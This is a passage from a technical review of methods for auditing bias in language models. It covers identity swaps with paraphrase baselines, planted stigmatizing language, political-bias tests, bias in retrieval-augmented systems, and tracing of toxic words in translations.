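All five models exceeded the 5% flip rate that Young and Matthews had set in advance as the most that chance would explain. But three changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when the patient's identity was removed. Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate therefore looks like general instability rather than sensitivity to gender. The comparison is imperfect because removing the age may make some cases harder to rate. Young and Matthews repeated runs on unchanged inputs only for Gemini, which flipped 0.4% of the time.

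The models rank differently when compared by the direction of their flips. DeepSeek's flip rate was ordinary, but DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 770 pairs and the man in about 360. With identity removed, the two counts were equal. This is good evidence that DeepSeek treated women as less urgent because of something in the identity line. In a further test that changed only the gender, the ratio was still 1.57 for DeepSeek but fell to 1.00 for Gemini, whose bias appeared only when the name and gender changed together.

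Repeat runs of the same input may not be a strict enough baseline, because swapping the person's identity also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical exam questions and found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. An auditor who tested only the gender swap might have reported a serious gender bias.

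A matched paraphrase has to alter about as many words as the identity swap does. In one study's test, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. The same study also retested two Llama models on medical decisions, changing either the patient's gender or the writing style. Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had a larger effect than the noise between repeat runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a matched paraphrase.

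Several published figures may partly reflect the effect of adding any text to the input, not just demographic information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, reports that adding a demographic description to medical questions changed 20.3% of answers across six models. We can't tell how much of this was a response to demographics without knowing how often an irrelevant addition of the same length would change the answers.

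The paraphrase baseline can also hide a real bias if the auditor only counts changed answers. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40% (−0.5 in log-odds). That shift was too small to change most answers, but it would matter if another system used the model's scores to rank people.

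These methods need some adapting for summaries. Yang and colleagues used the probabilities of fixed answers to measure small shifts, and these probabilities have no direct equivalent in free text. An auditor of summaries could instead count the conditions mentioned, as Rickman did, and compare the effect of the gender swap with that of a paraphrase that changes the text by the same amount. Another possible baseline is to swap names within a group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses this baseline in an audit of hiring, for example by replacing one white woman's name with another that is about equally common.

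### Newer models, and decisions versus summaries

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give opioids. Each comparison was between patients of different race or sex, with the same case and seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. In an earlier round with four models, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

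The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patient received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, give a reason to doubt that tests of a model's decisions also show how it summarises. They took 70 requests, such as loan and visa applications, from an existing dataset and varied the applicant's age, gender and background. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject each one and, separately, to summarise it.

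When the text stated the applicant's identity, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women, younger people and African Americans. In Dutch, GPT-4o was 3.7 percentage points more likely to approve African-American applicants than European-American ones across all 70 requests, and 19.5 points more likely across the ten whose outcome was not nearly certain. The models' summaries hardly differed by identity. Huijzer and Chen tested this by masking the words that revealed identity and asking the models to decide again from the summary alone. Only one comparison, involving 25-year-olds and GPT-3.5, showed a significant difference, and it may have been due to chance.

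A model can therefore discriminate when it makes a decision and still summarise fairly. The reverse may also be possible, so passing the pain test does not show that a model will write patient notes fairly.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing the name on a résumé changed the scores based on its summary, even though the average gaps between groups vanished. The changes were concentrated in extreme cases. Applicants can lose out arbitrarily even when no group is worse off overall.

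OpenAI runs a related test in which the name belongs to the user rather than to someone in a document. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers 66 tasks and six models, mostly in English, with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The *GPT-5.6* system card also includes such a test. This kind of test measures whether the model answers people differently depending on who is asking, so it is a poor substitute for changing the patient's identity in a set of notes.

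### Limits of identity swaps

Some texts are no longer believable when the person's gender is changed. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, and kept only short records, partly because long ones are more likely to contain such details. The triage audit excluded 4,577 visits related to pregnancy and childbirth before sampling its cases. These exclusions make the comparisons cleaner, but they also remove situations in which gender may affect a summary most.

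Names are imperfect signals of identity. A first name can suggest age and class as well as gender or race, so an effect found with one name may not hold for the whole group. Using several names per group helps. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same identity produced only partly overlapping changes, so swapping names can lead to different conclusions than stating the identity explicitly.

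Sometimes a difference between the outputs is appropriate. A doctor who reads about severe abdominal pain will consider pregnancy for a young woman and not for a man, and a summary that reflects this is not unfair. Yang and colleagues note that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. So the auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

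Identity swaps also miss any bias that affects both versions equally. If a nurse calls the patient "difficult", the word is in the notes for both Mr Smith and Mrs Smith, and a model that repeats it in both summaries passes the test. A model that adds "difficult" to every summary of a patient who refused a scan also passes. Detecting bias copied from the notes requires changing the judgement in them, for instance by planting a stereotype. Paired labelling can detect bias the model adds.

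For the same reason, a model that passes can still produce worse summaries for women in practice. Suppose social workers record men's falls in detail but write only that women are "unsteady". When the auditor swaps a woman's identity for Mr Smith's, the model gets the same vague note and writes an equally vague summary. The auditor finds no bias in the model, but summaries of the real women's files still understate their falls.

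## Experiments that vary how biased the input is

An auditor can measure how much bias a model takes from its source with a technique called planted bias. The auditor prepares a neutral input, makes a second version that contains a known amount of biased material, and compares the outputs. The neutral version is the baseline because any bias in its output must have come from the model.

Suppose 1,000 notes each use neutral words to describe a patient refusing a scan, and a model calls the patient difficult in 5% of its summaries. The auditor then adds the word "difficult" to every note, and the rate rises to 70%. Adding the word raised the rate by 65 percentage points, but paired labelling would have classed the full 70% as carried over from the notes.

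Planting also halves the labelling work, because the auditor already knows which inputs are biased. The outputs still need labels, but mistakes matter less here. If the labeller catches 90% of biased summaries and wrongly flags 5% of neutral ones, the measured difference shrinks from 65 points to 55, and a model that ignored the planted word would still show no difference.

The two versions of the input should state the same facts at about the same length, since any change of wording can alter an output. Swapping a biased sentence for a neutral one is better than deleting it.

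### Remarks about different patients

In an audit of AI-written clinical notes, researchers planted stereotyped remarks in dialogues between doctors and patients and varied the patient's identity. When the doctor made a remark about poverty, GPT-4o carried it into the note 64.5% of the time at baseline, and the rate varied by up to 9.7 percentage points across patients' races.

The 64.5% mainly measures input-driven bias, because the doctor made the remark and the note repeated it. Whether repeating it is a fault depends on what the note is for. A verbatim record should keep the remark, but a handover note for the next doctor probably should not. The 9.7-point difference, if real, is generation-driven, because the doctor made the same remark about everyone. Neither swapping identities in a neutral dialogue nor planting the remark for only one kind of patient would have revealed this difference.

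But the highest and lowest of several rates always differ somewhat by chance. If a model carried over the remark 64.5% of the time for each of four groups, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about ten points with 100 notes per group and about three points with 1,000. The 9.7-point gap is poor evidence of racial bias unless repeat runs of the same dialogues vary by much less than that.

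### Increasing the amount of stigmatizing language

An auditor can plant different amounts of bias in the input to see whether more bias has a larger effect. Huang and colleagues did this in the study of treatment decisions described earlier. Clinical experts wrote a neutral case description for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing versions, seven of each of three types.

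| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Each condition had 15 versions of the text, one neutral and 14 with different types and amounts of stigma. The researchers combined each version with 128 patients who differed in name, age, gender and race (or, for sickle cell disease, sexual orientation), which made 1,920 queries per model and condition. The model chose one of four treatment plans. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans each scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100. The researchers measured bias as the change from the same model's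 score on the neutral text.

Treatment scores fell steadily as the number of stigmatizing sentences rose from one to four to seven. Language that doubted the patient's symptoms lowered them most. The models also filled in a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure how much clinicians like and respect a patient. Those scores fell in all nine models and all four conditions, and language that blamed the patient lowered them most. Sickle cell disease had the smallest change in treatment scores but the largest change in questionnaire scores.

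The wording pairs aren't perfectly matched. The "doubt" pair in the table changes only the tone, but in the "blame" pair "sometimes" becomes "frequently", and the "maligning" version drops the number of pain crises. Such differences in medical history could justify different treatments, so some of the measured effect may come from changed facts rather than tone.

Huang and colleagues told the most affected model for each condition to rewrite the text neutrally before deciding. This worked less well than giving the model more time to reason, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They conclude that models are bad at recognising stigmatizing language even though it influences them. They may be right, but missing information may also help explain the result, because a rewrite can't restore a fact that the stigmatizing version left out.

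The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's identity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the stigmatizing texts had up to 21 passages changed, while the identity swaps changed only a few words. It is still a reason not to rely on identity swaps alone.

The study measured how models react to biased notes, not how much of the bias they would copy into a summary. It also set the temperature, which controls randomness in sampling, to zero, so a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. That answer can flip after a small shift in probabilities if two options were almost tied, or stay the same after a large shift if one option was far ahead. The 128 patients per version reduce this problem but don't show how much a user's results would vary at ordinary settings.

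### Politically slanted prompts

The wording of a user's question can also be biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

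OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and a moderate amount on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the largest effect. Because GPT-5 and the older models all followed this pattern, OpenAI could report both that its newer models were about 30% less biased and that they were less affected by slanted prompts. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, did not score zero. A low but nonzero score on a neutral prompt may therefore reflect how strict the grader is, and the increase from neutral to charged prompts is more informative than either score alone.

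However, the five prompts on a topic often differ in content as well as tone. On immigration, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one is about why the US doesn't use its military there. On families, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?" and the charged liberal one is about conservatives and abortion. A narrower question tends to get a narrower answer, whatever its tone. The charged liberal prompts may also have been more extreme than the charged conservative ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the request the same and change only the loaded words.

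Anthropic's test gives the model two opposite requests, with no neutral version, and compares how well the model carries them out. In the example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens healthcare. Both answers should be one-sided, because the user asked for that. The model fails if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. A model that exaggerated equally for both sides could pass.

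Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude models did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, so the lowest score is also the one that depends most on the choice of grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

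All these models are now out of date, and a test of newer ones had less favourable results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that only left-leaning arguments appeared in 80% of GPT-5.5's answers, 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude presented both sides in the other 57%. These results don't necessarily contradict the companies' own. Prompting a model for one side and then the other cannot show which side it would favour when the prompt doesn't specify one, and OpenAI's score averages five faults, some of them rare. To measure the bias a model adds by itself, an auditor needs to look at its answers to neutral questions separately.

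### Stereotyped documents in the model's input

In RAG, the user's question may be neutral while the documents the system retrieves are not. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested the effect of such documents by controlling which ones the system could retrieve. The collection held 64,142 single-sentence documents, written in pairs, such as one that says women don't know how to drive and one that says the same of men. From these pairs, the researchers built a set of stereotyped sentences, a set of their opposites and a mixed set. For each question, the system retrieved the ten most similar sentences.

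The questions came from BBQ, a standard test of stereotyping. An ambiguous BBQ question lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, a boy and a girl have just joined a maths class, and the question is which of them performs poorly. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score is:

bias score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

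A model that always chose the stereotyped answer would score 100. One that always said "unknown" would score zero, as would one that guessed in both directions equally often. These are the scores for Qwen-72B-Instruct on ambiguous questions about gender:

| Documents supplied | Bias score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.45 |
| Stereotyped | 12.21 |
| Mixed | 5.80 |
| Opposite | 0.79 |

The model correctly answered "unknown" to 98.26% of the questions without documents and to 86.21% with stereotyped documents. Combined with the bias scores, these accuracy figures mean that stereotyped answers rose from about 0.6% of the total to about 13%, while counter-stereotyped answers stayed near 1%. The model had almost no measurable bias without documents, so nearly all of the 13% depended on the sentences the researchers supplied.

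The baseline is flawed, though, because it contains no documents rather than neutral ones. Adding ten sentences about men and women may lead a model to guess instead of answering "unknown", whatever those sentences claim. The mixed set, which is the closest to a balanced input, raised the score by about six points. That rise could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. If it is real, comparing the stereotyped set with no documents exaggerates the effect of the stereotypes. The stereotyped and opposite sets differ by 11.4 points, and this difference can't come from the presence of documents alone, since both sets contain them.

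Stereotyped documents raised the score of all 16 models tested, and for ten of them the confidence intervals did not overlap. Opposite documents lowered the score of 13 and slightly raised it for the other three, including Qwen-72B-Instruct. For two smaller models, Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of stereotyped sentences in the collection:

| Stereotyped share | Qwen-7B-Instruct | Qwen-14B-Instruct |
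|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.17 | −8.43 |
| 25% | 11.50 | −5.26 |
| 50% | 15.43 | −3.08 |
| 75% | 20.73 | 2.63 |
| 100% | 24.01 | 4.61 |
| No documents | 10.02 | −2.38 |

In both columns, the score rises with the share of stereotyped sentences. The larger model matches its score without documents when roughly half the sentences are stereotyped, while the smaller one does so only when none are. An auditor therefore can't assume that a collection with equal numbers of opposing documents will leave a model's own bias unchanged.

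The proportion of stereotyped documents doesn't fully measure how biased the input is. With the mixed collection, a keyword search retrieved the lowest share of stereotyped sentences (46%) but gave GPT-3.5 its highest score, 17.41. A search by meaning retrieved 59% and gave a score of 9.77. Some sentences have more influence than others, presumably because they are closer to the question or more blunt.

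The effect also appeared on questions about subjects the collection did not cover. Sentences about gender, race, age and religion raised Qwen-7B-Instruct's score on questions about physical appearance from 10.79 to 23.54. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as bias about one group spreading to others. The absence of neutral documents matters even more here, because irrelevant text might also have raised the score.

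When the question did contain the answer, stereotyped documents usually had much less effect. For Qwen-72B-Instruct, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases changed only from 1.19 to −0.50. A summariser's input normally contains the facts, so stereotyped documents may affect it less than the figures for ambiguous questions suggest. But the prompts in these experiments warned the models that the documents might contain stereotypes and might not be relevant, which most real systems don't do.

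### The model, the retriever and the documents

RAG has at least three places where bias can enter: the model, the document collection, and the retriever that searches it. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, proposed a simple equation that relates them:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the system's output, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the model when it has no documents. The sensitivity, s, is how much R changes when E changes, and ε covers everything else. Each bias is the share of items that favour one group minus the share that favour the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. E depends on both the retriever and the collection, because the system can only retrieve what the collection contains.

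They tested the equation with questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as which famous athlete broke multiple records, and with choices between a liberal and a conservative statement. They retrained a small retriever to produce 20 versions for gender and 20 for politics, ranging from strong bias in one direction to strong bias in the other. They then connected these versions to six language models and supplied one document per question. The bias in the output rose roughly linearly with the bias in the documents.

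Sensitivity was high for gender in all six models, which is unsurprising because the answer is a name and the document often contains one. For politics, sensitivity was generally lower, varied a lot between models, and had no fixed relation to the model's own bias. Mistral, for example, had a strong liberal bias but still responded to the documents more than the Gemma models, whose own bias was weak.

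The results for Llama 3.1 8B expose a difficulty with the equation. Negative values mean a bias towards men or towards liberal views.

| | Model alone (L) | Retrieved documents (E) | Whole system (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
| Politics | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

On politics, the model and the documents both leaned liberal, so the system should have leaned at least as far as the model alone, but it leaned considerably less. For the equation to hold, ε has to be at least +0.35, which is too large to dismiss as noise. Kim and colleagues attribute ε to factors such as the quality and relevance of the document. Giving the model any document seems to have weakened its own preference. If so, an audit of the model without documents overstates how much political bias it contributes to the finished system. A better estimate is the output bias on the fitted line where E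 is zero, meaning the documents favour each side equally often.

The retriever and the collection also interact. Kim and colleagues built a collection of 352 documents about men and women and varied the proportion about each. With an ordinary retriever, the output bias changed linearly with the collection's bias. With a heavily skewed retriever it did not, probably because it keeps finding documents about the group it favours until hardly any are left.

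One recommendation is to skew the retriever in the opposite direction to the model, so that the two biases cancel. For Llama 3.1 8B, the output was gender-balanced when the retrieved documents favoured women by 0.38. This fixes the average, but individual answers can still contain opposite errors that add up to zero.

Most systems retrieve several documents, and models don't give them all equal weight. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own weight:

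R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + ε

To estimate the weights, they set the probability that each position would hold a document from one group rather than the other, and ran the system on every combination of settings. Five positions with three settings each gave 243 combinations per model. They fitted the equation to four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest.

For politics, the predictions explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in output bias in all four models (R² from 0.899 to 0.987). For gender, they were excellent with two documents, but with five documents they explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B. The weights also differed by model, and in Llama the first documents had the largest weights. In the five-document gender tests, some positions had negative weights, meaning that a document favouring women in one of those positions was associated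 with slightly fewer women in the answers. An auditor who plants one biased document should therefore try it in more than one position.

Gemma's poor fit may be connected with refusals, which also distort the baseline. Zhao and colleagues count a refusal as zero because it favours neither side. Without documents, Mistral refused every gender question and so scored zero. With one document from an ordinary search, it refused fewer than 1% and scored −0.782. Because the baseline contains no answers to measure, these scores don't show that Mistral itself has no gender bias or that the documents supplied all of it.

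Gemma's political results are even harder to interpret. Without documents, it refused 178 of 200 questions and scored −0.10, so 21 of its 22 answers were liberal. With one document, it gave 169 answers, of which 101 were liberal, and scored −0.165. The documents therefore made Gemma more biased if refusals count as neutral, but much less biased if only answers count. The 22 questions it answered without documents may also be unrepresentative. Any audit of this kind needs to report the refusal rate next to the score.

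Both research groups fitted a separate line to each model, and the slopes differed, which suggests that how much a biased document matters depends on the model. A good straight-line fit doesn't show that bias from the model and bias from the documents simply add up, because only the documents varied within each line.

### Why the shares may not add up

To see how two sources of bias combine, an auditor has to test all four combinations of model and input. Suppose these are the shares of biased outputs:

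| | Neutral input | Biased input |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | 2% | 10% |
| Biased model | 6% | 30% |

The rate is 2% with neither source of bias, 6% with only the model's, 10% with only the input's, and 30% with both. How much of the 28-point increase is attributed to each source depends on which one the auditor adds first. If the auditor adds the model's bias first, the model's share is 4 points and the input's is 24. If the auditor adds the input's bias first, the model's share is 20 points and the input's is 8. The data give no reason to prefer either order.

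The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, takes the average over all possible orders. With two sources:

model's share = ½ × [(6 − 2) + (30 − 10)] = 12 points

input's share = ½ × [(10 − 2) + (30 − 6)] = 16 points

These do add up to 28. But the separate effects are only 4 and 8 points, and the remaining 16 points appear only when both sources are present. The Shapley value gives half of that interaction to each source, which is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show it is the true division. The method also takes more work with more sources. A system with a model, a retriever and a document collection requires testing eight combinations and has six possible orders.

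Whether the model and the input interact depends on the scale. In this example, the biased model triples the rate with either input, from 2% to 6% and from 10% to 30%. The two effects are therefore independent when measured as ratios, but they amplify each other when measured in percentage points, since the model adds 4 points with one input and 20 with the other.

Someone deciding what to fix can compare how much each fix would lower the rate, without dividing the rise between the input and the model. Replacing the biased input would cut the rate from 30% to 6%, and replacing the biased model would cut it to 10%. These reductions of 24 and 20 points add up to more than the whole 28-point rise because fixing either source also removes the interaction between them.

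Nobody has a perfectly unbiased copy of a model to put in the top row, but extra training can produce a less biased one. Zhang and colleagues did this with 8,000 dialogues that paired a less biased response with a more biased one. The scores below are again for ambiguous gender questions.

| | No documents | Stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 5.65 | 14.68 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, retrained | 3.42 | 10.06 |
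| Qwen-7B-Instruct, original | 10.02 | 24.01 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct, retrained | 6.25 | 21.68 |

Retraining Llama lowered its score by 2.2 points without documents and by 4.6 points with stereotyped ones. Retraining Qwen lowered its score by 3.8 points without documents but only 2.3 points with stereotyped ones, so the benefit was smaller when the input was biased. This contrast between the models could be due to chance, since elsewhere in the same tests the confidence intervals overlapped even for a difference of more than six points.

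Changing the prompt gave a clearer result. Zhang and colleagues had models answer once with the social groups replaced by placeholders, then again with the first answer as a guide and an instruction to ignore stereotypes. This cut Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 10.02 to 0.69 without documents, but only from 24.01 to 23.0 with stereotyped documents.

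## Tracing biased words to the source text or to the model

Identity swaps and planted bias show how a model behaves across many inputs. An auditor who finds an offensive word in a single output may also want to know where it came from. Tracing methods estimate how much an output word or sentence depended on each part of the input, on the words the model had already written, or on particular training examples. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain models in general and have applied only a few to bias.

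### Toxic words that appear only in the translation

Translation is the simplest case because a translation should keep the meaning of its source and add nothing. "Added toxicity" means toxic words in a translation whose source has none, such as a Catalan insult where the English had "gangly". In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for it by translating 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a model from Meta. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset that fits nearly 600 descriptions of people into templates, as in "I am a disabled parent". A translation counted as toxic if it contained a word from that language's list of profanities, insults, slurs and sexual terms. None of the English sentences was toxic by the same test.

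Between 0% and 5% of the translations were toxic, depending on the language, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The 5% maximum is partly artificial, because the researchers had dropped languages with higher rates, whose word lists seemed faulty. The rate also depended on who the sentence described, at 1.5% for terms about sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for ability. Nonsense words such as "blicket" had the highest rate (3.0%), so some of the toxicity probably comes from unfamiliar words.

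Some of these cases may be amplification instead. The templates include "I hate" followed by a group, which is plainly hostile even though it contains no listed word. Templates that expressed hatred were the most likely to produce toxic translations.

Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight languages.

| Output language | Flagged translations | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% |
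| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% |
| French | 898 | 0.1% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 59.2% |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | – |

Most of the flags were right, but the Persian and Chinese lists were poor. The speakers also read up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found missed toxicity in fewer than 3% of them. They counted only variants of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, so they would not have counted insults that the list lacked altogether.

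### Source contribution

A model can add a toxic word to a translation by mistranslating a harmless source word or by hallucinating a word that corresponds to nothing in the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, a method that can help distinguish these cases. It estimates how much the source and the translation so far each contributed to each output word.

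A translation model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for a word by combining the vectors of other words. ALTI+ splits the new vector v into the parts that came from each word, and gives a larger share to parts that are closer to v. If t_j is the part from word j:

share of word j = max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − t_j‖) / (the sum of the same quantity over all words)

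Here ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. The shares in each layer add up to 1. ALTI+ combines the layers by multiplying the shares along each path from an input word to the output word, then adding the products. The source contribution is the total for all the source words, and the rest is the contribution of the words the model has already generated.

Meta's translation team used ALTI+ to examine individual toxic words in translations into English.

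| Source language | Word in the English output | Source contribution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | "idiots" | 0.35 | Invented, in a sentence about biological clocks |
| Kurdish | "penis" | 0.68 | Mistranslation of a word for "claw" |
| German | "Nazis" | 0.77 | Accurate translation |

The accurate translation has the highest score, so a high source contribution shows only that the model was using the source, not that anything went wrong. Someone still has to read the source to see whether the model used it correctly.

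A low source contribution is also ambiguous. The model wrote "idiots" straight after "self-absorbed", and ALTI+ attributed "idiots" mostly to that word. But the Wolof sentence describes the clocks as self-sustaining, which may have led the model to write "self-absorbed". The source can therefore influence a word through earlier output words, and the word's source contribution doesn't include that influence.

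The large study shows that we can infer little about a single word from its score. Averaged over all the languages, the source contribution was 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words. Some of that gap comes from which source words are involved, since it was smaller among output words that matched a description of a person, such as "disabled" (40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the rest).

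Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination. Among the words that matched a description, 54% of the toxic ones fell below that threshold, but so did 45% of the others. The score of 0.35 for "idiots" would not have stood out in this study either, although it came from a different translation direction. Human reviewers checked only whether words were toxic, so we don't know how often the 40% threshold correctly separates invented words from mistranslated ones.

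The difference between toxic and non-toxic words was statistically significant in 84% of languages but small on average. Languages with lower average source contributions did not have more toxicity (correlation 0.02).

Adding a second signal helped a little. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured how consistently the model translated each description when only the noun changed, for example from "parent" to "child". Translations with both a low source contribution and very inconsistent wording made up 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. Even in this group, only 0.60% of translations had a toxic word for the description, compared with 0.30% overall. They say the signal is for explaining toxicity, not detecting it.

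Developers can reduce added toxicity without knowing its cause. In *ReSeTOX*, García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) had a model adjust its internal values whenever a toxic word appeared and then choose the word again, which cut added toxicity by 57% on average. The new word was not always correct; in one example, an obscene Spanish translation of "dreadlocked grandfathers" became one meaning "daring grandfathers".

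### Removing parts of the input

ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal values, and it was designed for translation models that read the source with one network and write with another. Most current language models use a single network for both. The usual tracing method for these models is to delete part of the input and measure how much less likely the same output becomes. For an input x, an output y and a part i:

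score of part i = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without part i)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of calling a patient difficult in a summary, and deleting one sentence from the notes cuts that chance to 5%. That sentence scores log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. A sentence scores zero if deleting it doesn't change the chance.

Scoring every part this way takes one run of the model per part, so long documents need many runs. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of runs by deleting random sets of sentences, recording the probability of the original output each time, and fitting a linear model with one weight per sentence. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) developed a method whose number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the input. The method assumes that the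 model responds to deletions with a certain smoothness, and they tested it on a model with only about a billion parameters.

Deleting one part of the source at a time fails when two parts carry the same information. If two nurses each called the patient difficult, deleting either remark alone may change nothing, so both would score close to zero. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model added the word "difficult". Deleting both remarks together would reveal their effect.

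Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found this kind of overlap in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They gave Qwen3 32B cybersecurity questions with six passages each, and used ContextCite to find the most important passage for each question. That passage alone gave 57% of the accuracy improvement that all six gave together. But removing it from the six reduced the improvement by only 7%, because the other passages could largely replace it.

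Removal methods usually need the probabilities of the output words. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that the companies behind leading models often withhold such internal information. An auditor can instead generate many summaries with and without a given source sentence and count how often the biased word appears. This reverses the planting experiment and needs far more runs.

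Quicker alternatives exist, but they are less reliable. One is to look at the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that this works for some models but gives very inaccurate results for others. Another is to ask the model which words mattered. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes cases in which deleting a word changed a model's output even though the model had predicted it would not.

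### How accurate removal methods are

Removal methods do well on tests that also use removal. On news articles from CNN/DM, ContextCite scored 0.94 out of 1 for predicting how other deletions would affect Llama 3 8B's output. Trinh and colleagues point out that such tests favour removal methods, so they designed a different kind of test.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then paired each question with three passages from that collection and three from texts held out of training. Fine-tuning changed which passages the four tracing methods ranked as most important. The rankings before and after overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers also adapted each method to guess which passages the model had already learned from. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

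Deleting a passage from the input doesn't delete what the model learned in training, so a passage that repeats something from training gets a low score even if it supports the answer. The same should apply to stereotypes. If a model tends to call patients difficult when they refuse a scan, deleting the nurse's "difficult" from the input may change the output little.

That low score is a mistake if the auditor wants to find the passages that supported an answer, as Trinh and colleagues did. But if the auditor wants to know whether the summary would have been fairer without the nurse's remark, the score correctly indicates that it would not.

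These tests used factual questions and news articles, and none involved bias. The models were also much smaller than today's best. Before relying on a removal method, an auditor should try it on inputs with planted bias, where the right answer is known.

### Comparing probabilities under two inputs

A related method keeps the output fixed and compares the probability of each word with and without the whole source:

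dependence of word w = log P(w | source, earlier output) − log P(w | earlier output)

A value near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the word without the source. This measure has the same weakness as ALTI+. If the summary already says that the patient "refused two scans and was", the model may be likely to continue with "difficult" even without the notes. The word then appears independent of the notes, although the refusals in the summary came from them.

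An auditor can also use two inputs to generate new text. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, changed how a model picks each word so that it favours words that are likely under one input and unlikely under the other. If Δ(w) is the word's probability under the first input minus its probability under the second, the new probability is:

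P_new(w) ∝ P(w | first input, earlier output) × exp(λ × Δ(w))

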